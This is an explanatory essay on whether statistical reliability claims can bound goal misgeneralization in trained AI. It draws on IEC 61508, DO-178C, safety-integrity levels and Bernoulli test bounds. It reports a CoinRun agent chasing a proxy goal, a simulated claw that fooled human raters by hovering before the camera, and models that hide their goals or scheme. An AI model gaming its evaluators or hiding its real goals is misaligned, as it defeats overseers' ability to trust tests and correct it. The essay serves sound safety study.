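# Goal misgeneralization as a systematic fault and the limits of statistical reliability claims

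## Random failures, systematic failures and misgeneralized goals

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the one its developers intended. The term comes from machine learning, but engineers of aircraft controls, railway signals and chemical plants have long had to decide how much they can infer from a run of successful tests about a defect that appears only in particular circumstances. Suppose a model behaves as required in a million tests. The results would be the same whether it had learned the intended goal or a wrong goal that leads to the same behaviour on every test input.

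Someone could use such a record to claim, say, that the model fails less than once in a hundred thousand uses. Engineers routinely make such claims about parts that wear out. They are much more reluctant to make them about design mistakes, and the main international standard on the subject gives a reason why. People disagree about whether a wrongly learned goal is more like a worn part or a design mistake, and the dispute is hard to follow without the engineers' vocabulary.

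### Fault, error and failure

"Fault", "error" and "failure" are nearly interchangeable in ordinary speech, but Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues arrange them in a causal chain in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, a wording that allows for the fact that people usually have to infer the cause afterward.

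A pension program that stores years as two digits contains a fault from the day a programmer writes it. In 2000 the program computes a negative age, which is an error in its memory, and if it then stops somebody's payments, that is a failure. Avižienis and colleagues call a fault dormant until it causes an error, and many errors never lead to a failure. Similarly, a fault in a learned model is a defect in what the network has learned, and a failure is an occasion when the system departs from its required behaviour. The term "error" is harder to apply to learned models because, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, machine-learning theorists use it for a distance between functions, such as the gap between the target function and the closest one that a given type of model can represent.

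Whether a system has failed depends on what it was required to do, which is hard to establish for trained systems. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a system violates its specification, but also when it meets a specification that misdescribed what the system was for. A conventional safety system has a written specification to check, whereas Lundteigen (2026) observes in *Functional Safety* that an AI system's specification is implicit in its training data. This is one of her reasons for reading the current edition of the standard as not permitting AI in safety functions.

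### Worn relays and software bugs

The standard is IEC 61508, which covers safety systems built from electrical, electronic and programmable parts. More specific standards for cars, railways and process plants derive from it. The current edition is the second, from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of a third. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) reproduces the standard's two central definitions in full.

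A random hardware failure is a failure, "occurring at a random time", that results from one or more of the ways in which hardware degrades. For example, a relay is a switch that an electromagnet opens and closes, and each operation erodes the contacts a little until they stick. Equipment contains many components that degrade at different rates, and manufacturing tolerances spread the failure times further, so a large population of relays fails at a predictable rate even though each relay fails at an unpredictable time. A technician can repair the system by replacing the worn relay with a new one of the same type.

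A systematic failure is one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which people can eliminate only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the documentation or something similar. For example, a program might open a relief valve when the pressure in a vessel gets too high, but store the pressure in a variable that can only hold values up to 255. Whenever the pressure reaches 256, the stored value wraps round to zero and the valve stays shut. According to notes to the definition, maintenance without modification will usually leave the cause in place, and one can induce a systematic failure by simulating its cause. Here, installing the same program on a new computer would not fix the fault, and a tester could reproduce the failure by feeding in a reading of 256.

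Ladkin explains "random" in this context: "It means that your kit breaks." The word does not have its statistical meaning here. Every other failure of a safety-related system is classed as systematic by default, however erratic it looks to the user.

Random and systematic failures are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Analog Devices' *Are All Random Failures Systematic?*, a blog post by an engineer at the chip maker, argues that wear-out is often a design mistake, because somebody chose a component unfit for the temperatures it would meet. Even an isolated chip failure may turn out to be one that a wider track would have prevented. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, describes an accident that is hard to classify for this reason. In May 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after a thrust reverser, a device for braking on the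 runway, deployed in flight. An interlock should have made that impossible. Later tests showed that its rubber seals could grow brittle with age and shed particles, which could lodge in a valve and keep it from closing. The failure looks random because ageing is a form of degradation, but it also looks systematic because a new seal of the same compound would grow brittle too, and only a design change would fix the problem permanently.

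Despite these borderline cases, the distinction matters in practice. A systematic weakness, as Analog Devices' engineer stresses, is present in every product of the type. A second relay is a real safeguard against the failure of the first, because two relays seldom wear out in the same hour. A second copy of the valve program offers no such protection, because it fails at the same reading and the same moment as the first. The same is true of copies of an AI model with identical weights (the numbers set by training), at least for any fault those weights contain.

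### Targets for hardware, grades for software

Engineers designing a safety function under IEC 61508 first work out how much risk it has to remove, and express it as a safety integrity level (SIL). Each of the four levels has a target range. For a function needed less than once a year on average, such as an emergency shutdown, the target is a probability of failure on demand (pfd), which is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. For a function in frequent or continuous use, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the ranges as follows.

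| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A shutdown function with a pfd of 0.005 falls within SIL 2. It may fail once in 200 demands, so with one demand a year it fails to prevent the accident it guards against about once in 200 years.

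The words "randomly chosen occasion" conceal an assumption about which occasions arise, and how often. Reliability engineers call this the operational profile: the probability distribution of the inputs that a system meets in use. Write Q(x) for the probability that the next demand presents input x. A conventional program either handles x correctly or does not, so a fault in it marks out a fixed set of inputs T, its trigger region, on which the program fails. The contribution of that fault to the pfd is then

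pfd = Σ Q(x), summed over all x in T.

The only randomness in this sum is in which inputs the program receives. In a plant where the pressure never exceeds 200, the valve program's fault contributes nothing to the pfd. In a plant that runs at higher pressure, the same program may have an intolerable pfd, even though its code is unchanged.

For hardware, engineers can estimate such figures from experience. They count how often a type of valve or sensor has failed in the field and calculate the pfd of the whole function from the failure rates of its parts. Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company Exida that the field data cover 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications. A manufacturer with a thousand units in service would need 3.4 years to collect that much. Lundteigen adds that a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the data.

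Software does not wear out, so it has no wear-out failures to count. According to the notes that Ladkin quotes, engineers can quantify failure rates from random hardware failures with reasonable accuracy, but not rates from systematic failures, because "the events leading to them cannot easily be predicted". This claim concerns what engineers can know. A systematic fault still has a failure rate once the profile is specified, as the sum above shows. The rate is hard to estimate because T is unknown (a developer who knew it would correct the fault) and Q may be poorly known too.

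The standard therefore treats systematic faults differently. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* presents the SIL ranges as reliability measures for random hardware failures. For design mistakes, the SIL is a grade of the effort made to guard against them. For example, automated checking of error-prone programming constructs has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is highly recommended at SIL 3 and 4 in the tables that Lundteigen reproduces. A component whose makers have taken all the measures prescribed for a level receives the matching systematic capability, a grade from 1 to 4 for confidence that they have avoided or controlled its systematic faults.

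The third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states in its introduction that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but nevertheless allows a developer who has met all the requirements to treat the numerical target as achieved. A SIL 3 label on software therefore records how people built and checked it, and does not require anyone to have observed it failing less than once in a thousand demands.

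### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. The best known uses a simple video game called CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a network's weights so that actions leading to reward become more likely. In every training level, the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still moved through the level competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end.

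During training, going to the coin and going to the right required the same actions, so the reward did not favor either. If the researchers had tested the agent on a million new levels like those in training, its preference for going right would not have caused a single failure. In the sum above, the trigger region has zero probability under an operational profile where every coin is at the end of the level, but a high probability under one where the coins are scattered.

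Langosco and colleagues state the idea formally. Developers train an agent to maximize a reward function R, which is the intended objective. Some aspect of the environment then changes. The agent shows goal misgeneralization if it now collects little reward because it continues to act capably while appearing to optimize some other reward R′, its behavioural objective. To make "appearing to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the agent did. On one explanation an optimizer for some reward function produced it, and on the other a mere device did, a policy with no optimization behind it:

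p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R), summed over candidate rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d), summed over candidate devices d

The η terms are prior weights on the candidates. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralization when its reward in the new environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over the trajectories it produces there.

Two features of this definition matter for reliability. First, it concerns behaviour, so it doesn't assume that the network explicitly represents a goal. In the engineers' vocabulary, it describes a pattern of failures, and the fault would be whatever in the weights makes the agent move right. Second, it refers to a changed environment, and it applies only if R and R′ reward different behaviour there.

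Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training environment must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but diverge from it later. They consider both conditions weak and expect most realistic tasks to meet them, though meeting both does not guarantee that the agent learns the wrong goal. The outcome depends largely on which objective is easier to learn. A proxy may be easier because it relies on simpler features than the intended objective or because it gives the agent more frequent guidance.

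### Incompetence and badly written rewards

An agent can also fail in a new environment by losing its competence. In CoinRun, it might die or get stuck. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call this capability misgeneralization and explain why it differs importantly from goal misgeneralization. An agent might plan with two learned parts, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better prediction should reduce incompetent behaviour, but if the scoring is systematically wrong, better prediction can make matters worse because the agent plans more competently towards the wrong goal. A general improvement in ability, which would ordinarily make an agent more reliable, therefore does not fix a misgeneralized goal. Langosco and colleagues also point out that an incompetent agent threatens only accidents,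 whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

A wrongly specified reward is a separate problem from a misgeneralized goal. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that developers trained through human feedback to grasp a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball, and the human judges rewarded it. A sufficiently careful audit of the rewards could have revealed this mistake. In CoinRun, such an audit would have found no mistake, because every level rewarded the agent only for reaching the coin, yet the agent still learned a different goal.

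With large language models, it is harder to tell a misgeneralized goal from a fault in the training rewards. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions that its developers did not want it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. Ngo and colleagues mention a conjecture, which they call speculative, that the model had learned a goal of being helpful that generalized too broadly. The training rewards may instead have been at fault, and deciding between the two explanations would require a close look at what the human raters rewarded.

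### Where chance enters a trained network

Delseny and colleagues call machine-learning algorithms "fundamentally stochastic", in contrast to the essentially deterministic algorithms of classical software. This is true of training, where the random starting weights and the order of the examples both affect the result. But once training ends and the weights are fixed, the network is a mathematical function that gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

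That output, though, is often a probability distribution. A game-playing network may assign a probability to each available move, and a language model assigns one to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). A separate step then draws from the distribution, and this draw brings chance back in. Suppose that a certain request gives a language model a probability of 0.001 of producing a harmful reply. The number is a fixed property of the weights and the request. A tester who sends the request once will almost certainly see nothing wrong, while a tester who sends it a thousand times has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The formula for the pfd needs only a small change to allow for this:

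pfd = Σ Q(x) f(x), summed over all inputs x,

where f(x) is the probability that the system fails when it receives x. For the valve program f(x) is always 0 or 1. For a model that samples its output it can lie anywhere between. If the operator instead has the software always pick the most probable token, the draw disappears and f(x) goes back to 0 or 1.

Goal misgeneralization does not fit the 2010 definitions neatly. The weights do not degrade, so a wrongly learned goal is not a random hardware failure like a worn contact. IEC 61508 classes every other failure as systematic, so the label applies, but only by default. ISO 12489, another reliability standard, which the Analog Devices engineer quotes, defines a systematic failure as one that "consistently occurs under particular conditions", and a reply that turns up once in a thousand draws is consistent only in its frequency. The example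 causes in IEC 61508 are human errors in specification, design and similar work, but no programmer wrote the agent's preference for the right-hand end of the level.

People have drawn four different conclusions about such systems. Some hold that failure rates are the wrong measure for faults of this kind, and that confidence has to come from rigorous development. Others answer that even a deterministic fault is triggered at some frequency in use, so testers can and should measure that rate. A more sceptical group distrusts any rate measured outside the conditions of use, because a learned goal may differ from the intended one in exactly the conditions that no test has sampled. Some designers prefer to assume that the fault is present, and build the system from diverse components and guards so that one wrong goal cannot determine the outcome by itself.

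## The view that systematic faults call for rigorous development, not failure rates

An engineer who knows how often relays stick can decide when to replace them and whether to install a backup. The failure rate of the faulty valve program doesn't help with either decision, because a new copy or a backup copy would have the same fault. The rate also doesn't show where the fault is, and once the fault is found, the obvious response is to correct it. Mechanical engineers sometimes ask for a reliability figure for the software in their systems. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reply that the figure is either 1 or 0.

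On this view, a failure rate can also do harm. If engineers give the software a figure, they combine it with the figures for the valve and the sensor to calculate the system's probability of failure on demand. Someone reading the total cannot tell that the valve's figure came from millions of hours in the field, while the software's came from inputs its testers happened to think of.

The same could happen with a learned goal. The CoinRun agent's success rate in levels like those in training would have badly misled an operator who relied on it and then scattered the coins. A developer could have worked on the fault itself by asking, before training, how the agent was supposed to tell the coin from the end of the level, and by moving some of the coins.

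### Airliner software and the case for proof

Civil aviation has worked on this principle for decades. DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011, gives developers of airborne software objectives that become more demanding as the possible consequences of a failure get worse. Developers who meet the objectives for a given software level receive credit for that level. But according to a passage that Daniels and Tudor quote, development to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", so safety assessors cannot use the levels as they use hardware failure rates. IEC 61508, by contrast, lets compliant developers treat the numerical target as achieved.

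The committee behind DO-178C also declined to give guidance on models that predict reliability from the development record, for example from the structure of the code or the rate at which testers find defects. It wrote that the methods then available "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". This judgement covers one family of predictions, not all software failure rates, and neither passage deals with failures counted by running the finished program. Daniels and Tudor object to most counting of that kind too, mainly because they think the chance of failure seldom stays the same from one run to the next.

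Daniels and Tudor would rather establish that software is safe before it enters service, using formal methods, mathematical techniques for stating what a program must do and proving that it does so. A proof covers every input that satisfies its assumptions, including inputs no tester would have tried. For the valve program, someone would have to prove that the valve opens at every dangerous pressure the sensor can report, and the proof would fail at 256. Daniels and Tudor recommend proof wherever practicable, and testing or simulation where more confidence is needed. They argue that faster processors have made automated proof affordable, and cite a Microsoft tool that checks other companies' Windows device drivers and has greatly reduced system crashes.

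Their other evidence is a blind trial that a group at Warwick University ran in 2018 on automotive functions containing 48 planted errors. Three people worked separately, one by manual review, one with a widely used verification tool and one with Modelworks, a formal tool made by Tudor's company. The person using Modelworks took 60 to 80 per cent less time, in one case 10 hours instead of 52, and also found an error that nobody had planted. But all three found all 48 planted errors, so the trial is better evidence that proof saves time than that it finds more errors.

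Proving that software meets a requirement does not help when the requirement is wrong, and Daniels and Tudor regard requirements as the weak link in avionics. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. Its ground spoilers and thrust reversers had deployed late because a requirement allowed them to deploy only when both main landing-gear struts registered the aircraft's weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software correctly implemented requirements that led it to apply full nose-down trim after a sensor failed. Daniels and Tudor conclude that developers should put their effort into better requirements, which they can write in formal languages and check with tools for gaps and contradictions.

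Like the CoinRun agent, the software in these accidents competently did the wrong thing. But the Warsaw investigators could find the requirement responsible, and engineers could then rewrite it. The CoinRun agent's weights contain no written requirement that someone could find to explain why it goes right.

### How a component earns its systematic capability

IEC 61508 requires the same care at every stage of development. Analog Devices' *Can AI Code Be Safe?* lists 16 properties that the standard expects of safety software, including completeness, correctness, freedom from ambiguity, predictability, repeatability and the ability to be safely modified. These properties are supposed to emerge from following a prescribed lifecycle, with more than 200 requirements that contribute to them, rather than being built in one at a time. What a property means depends on the stage. For example, a complete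 specification addresses every safety need identified in earlier stages, while complete testing covers every requirement in the software's design.

The measures also vary in strictness. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for developers and assessors, reproduces an informal scale from one of the standard's annexes.

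| Level of rigour | What it involves | Examples | Recommended minimum for |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | No objective acceptance criteria, or limited ones | Black-box testing based on judgement, field trials | SIL 1 and 2 |
| R2 | Objective criteria that can give high confidence in the property | Tests with coverage metrics, checklists | SIL 3, where available |
| R3 | Systematic reasoning that the property holds | Formal proof | SIL 4, where available |

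Field trials count only as R1, the lowest level of rigour, which fits the view that watching a system work is weak evidence about its design.

Developers first derive the software's requirements from those of the whole system, for every mode of operation, including start-up, maintenance and foreseeable abnormal conditions. The requirements must be complete, unambiguous and testable. Structured prose may be enough at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 3 the standard's tables highly recommend computer-aided specification tools, semi-formal methods and traceability in both directions between system and software requirements, and at SIL 4 they highly recommend formal methods. According to the guide, assessors should also examine how the requirements handle out-of-range values and "overflow and underflow of storage capacity". The valve program's fault is an overflow, so a reviewer working through that list could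 have caught it without running the program at a pressure of 256.

During design, engineers separate the safety functions from everything else and show that the other functions cannot interfere with them. They also look for single causes that could disable several parts at once. Programmers then follow coding rules, sometimes in a restricted language that makes whole classes of mistakes impossible. Testers check the modules separately and together, focusing on the limits of each range of values, where mistakes are especially common. For the valve program, they would test 255 and 256.

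An independent person can assess the software at SIL 1, but an independent organization is needed at SIL 4. At SIL 2 and 3 the choice depends on the project, and the guide lists complexity, novelty and inexperience with similar designs among the reasons for choosing the more independent assessor. Most of these reasons would apply to a neural network in a safety function.

Finally, developers control changes. They keep the specifications, source code, test results and any bought-in software under version control, along with every tool used to create or test the product. Before changing anything, they analyse what the change could affect, and they must be able to rebuild earlier versions. These practices support the properties of repeatability, a defined configuration and safe modification.

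### The measures that carry over to a trained network

Version control carries over most easily. Developers can keep the training data, labels, training code, random seeds and weights under the same controls as source code, and so know exactly which network is in service. Analysing the effect of a change is harder for a network than for conventional software. An engineer who edits one routine in the valve program can usually explain why the others still work. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) compares the main activities of safety software development with what developers can do for a learned component. It concludes that nobody can trace the effects of retraining in fine detail, so developers must revalidate the whole system after each retraining.

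The guide also has requirements for data, but they concern the settings that configure a conventional device. These settings must be consistent with the safety requirements, stay within permitted ranges and be protected against corruption and unauthorized changes. Similar controls on training data would catch some causes of failure, such as wrongly labelled images. They might have prevented the CoinRun fault if a reviewer had asked which features of the levels never varied. But a reviewer has to suspect a coincidence in the data before checking for it, and any large dataset contains many. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), for example, mentions a system for distinguishing bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background.

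Tool qualification, meaning evidence that the tools used in development can be trusted, applies to training software much as it applies to a compiler. It would detect a training program that computed its weight updates wrongly. But a training program produces behaviour that nobody has written down, so an engineer cannot compare its output with written instructions, as they can with a compiler. Langosco and colleagues' results do not depend on any malfunction in the training software, so a fully qualified tool could have produced the same agent.

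Test coverage is only partly useful for neural networks. Testers of ordinary code measure how many lines or branches their tests run. In a typical network, nearly every input passes through the same sequence of multiplications, so one test can run almost all the code and reveal very little. Testers can still measure how much of the intended range of conditions they have covered, such as weather, lighting or the position of a coin. But they lose the usual reason for letting one test stand for many. With ordinary software, they divide the inputs into groups that the program should treat alike, then test a few members of each group and the boundaries between them. Morikawa and Matsubara write that testers cannot apply these methods to learned components.

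Developers can also document and audit the training process. Morikawa and Matsubara adapted Automotive SPICE, a widely used scheme for assessing car-software development, for this purpose. Engineers would record choices such as the number of layers, the optimizer and the type of training data, and show independent authorities that they had followed each practice. This would make carelessness easier to spot. However, the two researchers accept that a learned component can give wrong outputs even when its developers have fully followed a reliable process.

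### The measures that have no counterpart

The largest gap is that for some tasks nobody knows how to write a specification. The National Academies' committee asks how one would specify that there is a car in an image, and describes the data as the real specification of a learned component. Such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every combination of inputs. Safety then depends on assuming that the network's response to a new input will fall sensibly between its responses to similar training examples.

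Other tasks are easy to specify. "Reach the coin, wherever it is" is clear and testable, and the CoinRun developers could have put it in a requirements document. That would not have changed what the network learned, because it was trained only on the levels and rewards, which fitted "go right" equally well. So better requirements, which Daniels and Tudor recommend for avionics, help with a network only if the developers also find a way to express them in the training data and rewards.

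Reviewers also can't check a network's logic as they would a conventional program's. They can read the valve program and see that a variable is too small, but a network's weights are numbers without individual explanations. Morikawa and Matsubara examined several techniques for explaining learned models and judged that none could support all the activities in their comparison, although combinations might partially support some. Interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network computes internally, has advanced a great deal since 2020 and may supply some of the missing evidence.

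Traceability would be especially useful against misgeneralized goals. In conventional development, reviewers trace each requirement forward to the code that implements it, and trace the code back to the requirements to check that the program does nothing that nobody asked for. If a programmer had written a routine that moved the agent right regardless of the coin, a reviewer tracing backward would have found no requirement to justify it. A neural network has no identifiable routine to trace back from, so an unwanted goal can stay in the weights unnoticed.

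Formal proof could in principle cover all inputs at once, but the National Academies' committee reports that existing methods do not scale to large, deep networks. They can certify robustness against some narrow classes of attack, such as small changes to the pixels of an image. As a result, verification "is forced to rely on testing". Supporters of rigorous development distrust testing as evidence about design faults, but their preferred alternatives are mostly unavailable for large networks. To be consistent, they should conclude that such a network should not carry a safety function by itself, which is roughly how Lundteigen reads the current edition of IEC 61508.

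### Classes of AI in the standards

Standards bodies have begun to define exceptions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469, starts from the position that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it. It describes learned functions as less "specification-driven" than ordinary software and more dependent on observed data. It also gives an example of how to extend the usual measures against systematic failures. The verification problems it lists include the lack of an advance specification, the difficulty of separating one behaviour from another and the limits of test coverage.

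The report sorts technology into three classes. Broadly, engineers can develop and review class I technology under the existing safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that secure the properties it needs. For class III technology, engineers cannot identify such methods. To give a qualitative indication of risk, the report combines the class with a usage level, which reflects how much the AI affects the final system.

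A model built on a known scientific relationship has better prospects under this scheme than one trained on phenomena that nobody can model. Continued learning in service lowers those prospects, because the model's behaviour gradually moves away from what the testers examined. A general-purpose language model would probably belong in class III for most safety functions, since no accepted set of methods ensures that it has the intended goals.

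TR 5469 is informative and does not impose requirements. A technical specification still in preparation, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is to set them. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for the first part, describes requirements for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI used as a tool to develop safety functions. Engineers are to use this part with existing safety standards. The third part will contain examples, and ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the comment period on its committee draft closed in April 2026.

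The third edition of IEC 61508 connects these documents to the main standard. In the 2025 draft of Part 1, IEC states that it "does apply to software algorithms of software technology class I", and to class II "in combination with the additional requirements provided in ISO/IEC TS 22440". The clause omits class III, which appears only in a note that allows engineers to apply SILs to hardware running software of any of the three classes. A manufacturer could therefore give a SIL to the processor running a class III network, but would have no basis in this clause for claiming that the standard covered the network itself.

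Part 3, on software, is harder to interpret. The corresponding item in IEC's 2025 draft begins "Does apply to" and names class I, then lists "software technology class II and III" after a semicolon, without a verb. This could mean that Part 3 also applies to classes II and III, or it could be left over from a sentence that excluded them. Part 1 makes full inclusion of class III unlikely.

Voting on the final drafts of both parts closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC still lists the new edition as in development, so the 2010 edition remains current. IEC's list of changes to Part 3 includes the clarification on AI, new requirements on support tools and regression testing, and a table that extends traceability across the whole software lifecycle. Stricter traceability will make it harder for a network to qualify by the ordinary route.

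### Whether the process works

Even for conventional software, nobody has shown that following the prescribed methods produces a particular failure rate. In *Software-Richtlinien für IEC 61508*, Ladkin (2010) pointed out that the software levels represent rates of dangerous failure, but the requirements on software amount to recommended development methods. Ladkin knew of no reliable measurements connecting the two. Some experts estimated that safety-critical industrial software had one to three errors per thousand lines, and Praxis, a British company, could show code with up to a hundred times fewer. But such results also reflect a company's culture and the continuity of its staff, which the requirements did not cover. Ladkin called the situation "disastrous" because a developer could comply without demonstrating any property of the finished software.

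Ladkin proposed demanding more checkable evidence. Developers would prove that the design satisfies the requirements, that the source code satisfies the design and that the compiled program matches the source code. They would also use statistical testing to demonstrate modest reliability. Apart from the statistical testing, this is close to what Daniels and Tudor recommend.

Daniels and Tudor answer doubts about the development process by citing the safety record of airliners. RTCA published DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, in 1992. Nearly 30 years later, 27,012 commercial jets were in service. No accident that destroyed an aircraft in passenger service had been traced to software that was developed to either version and failed to implement its requirements correctly.

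This record is strong but less conclusive than it sounds. It excludes accidents caused by wrong requirements, such as the 737 MAX crashes. Airliners also have backup systems and pilots, who can keep many software failures from becoming accidents, so it is unclear from the record how often the software failed. Ladkin's complaint was that the effect of DO-178B can't be separated from the effect of the companies' experience and culture.

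The reply also depends on counting accidents over a long period of use, even though it defends a view whose proponents distrust failure rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, two reliability researchers whom Daniels and Tudor quote, wrote in 1993 that developers who achieved extremely high dependability would not know it until the product had seen a great deal of use. Airliner software has now had much of that use. The developers of a newly trained network have no such record, and they cannot easily cite the airliners' record as evidence, because they have not done the specification, review and tracing that airliner software received.

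### Safety engineers on alignment safety cases

AI developers have also adopted the safety case from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) examine the safety cases that alignment researchers have proposed for the most capable AI systems, and object that most begin too late. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because its developers tested it and found no dangerous behaviour. They reply that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash".

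Feakins and colleagues want the argument to run from the start of development until the system goes out of service. Developers might, for example, alter the training data to limit a model's knowledge of weapons, or consider before choosing an architecture whether it would hide the model's reasoning. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some alignment researchers discuss such steps, though usually briefly. One proposal seems to imply that arguments about organizational culture matter only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest the opposite, since a careful organization is more necessary when a system is more capable and opaque.

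Feakins and colleagues also find the definition of a hazard unsettled. An influential framework concentrates on catastrophes that kill thousands of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. They ask whether a wrongly specified goal becomes a hazardous event only when the expected damage reaches that threshold, and who would decide. The same question arises for misgeneralized goals. In ordinary safety engineering, engineers record a defect that could cause harm in a hazard log early and make someone responsible for dealing with it.

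This criticism is persuasive about the order of work, but it does not fill the gaps in specification and review. Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large networks and note that frontier AI lacks the established standards from which other industries derive detailed safety requirements. Their example argument covers development, deployment and later monitoring for two hazards, one of which is a model that hides its real goals. To illustrate how that risk can be reduced, they cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for deception, used additional training to cut scheming from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. Those percentages are failure rates measured in tests, so even a safety case that starts with development still needs an explanation of how much evidence such rates provide.

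## The view that a deterministic fault still has a measurable failure rate

The CoinRun agent's preference for the right-hand end of the level is a fixed property of its weights, but its failure rate also depends on how often the coin is somewhere else. If one level in ten thousand has its coin out of place, an operator can't predict which level will produce the next failure, but can expect about one failure per ten thousand levels.

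Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, bases the case for measuring software failures on the difference between how a fault causes failures and when they occur. The word "systematic" describes the deterministic way a fault produces a failure. But users experience the failure process, the sequence of successes and failures in service, which is uncertain because nobody knows when an input that triggers the fault will next arrive. The same reliability measures therefore apply to worn relays and software bugs, although the models for estimating them usually differ. Littlewood calls the engineers' terminology "very misleading" because it suggests that they can deal with design faults without probabilities.

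The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached this position from a starting point close to that of Daniels and Tudor. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they grant that software reliability is in one sense meaningless, since a program either meets its specification or does not. However, the program receives unpredictable inputs from its environment, so its errors occur at random. Daniels and Tudor's answer of "1 or 0" describes whether the software contains a fault, but the mechanical engineer who asked for a figure wanted to know how often the system would fail.

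### From a clean record to a bound

To estimate the rate, testers need a model of how failures arrive. The simplest is the Bernoulli process, which also describes repeated coin tosses. The system receives a series of demands and either succeeds or fails on each one. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, state the model's two assumptions: each outcome is independent of earlier ones, and the probability of failure on demand (pfd), p, is the same for every demand.

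Both assumptions are plausible for a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a year may pass between demands, so the outcome of one is unlikely to affect the next. *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (Ladkin, 2022) describes a simplified shutdown device that monitors a single line. If the line stays high for a set time, the device must issue a shutdown command. It then resets all its memory to zero, so nothing carries over to the next demand.

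*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* (Ladkin, 2015) uses an imaginary urn to show that a deterministic program can satisfy the Bernoulli model. Each time the program runs, someone puts a ball in the urn with the input written on it, white for a success and black for a failure, so common inputs have more balls than rare ones. All the balls for a given input have the same colour, because the program always treats that input the same way. But if someone draws balls blindly, putting each one back before drawing the next, the colours form a Bernoulli process in which p is the share of black balls. The calculation uses only the colours of the balls and not the inputs written on them, which refutes a reliability expert's claim that the statistics in IEC 61508 hold only when every input is equally likely.

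Now suppose that a system handles n demands without a failure. Under the two assumptions, the probability of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. Testers choose a small probability α, such as 0.05, and find the value of p at which a clean record would have exactly that probability:

(1 − p)ⁿ = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

Any system with a higher p would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of getting through the test without a failure. The testers can therefore state, with confidence 1 − α (here 95 per cent), that

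p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

When n is large, α^(1/n) is close to 1 + (ln α)/n, so the bound is close to −(ln α)/n. Since −ln 0.05 is about 3 and −ln 0.01 is about 4.6, the bound is roughly 3/n at 95 per cent confidence and 4.6/n at 99 per cent.

After a million failure-free tests, the bound at 99 per cent confidence is 4.6 × 10⁻⁶, or about one failure in 217,000 demands. If the assumptions hold, a million clean tests are more than enough to support the claim that a model fails less than once in a hundred thousand uses. The confidence level describes how often such a test would catch a worse system. It is not the probability that this particular system meets the target, which also depends on what one had reason to believe beforehand.

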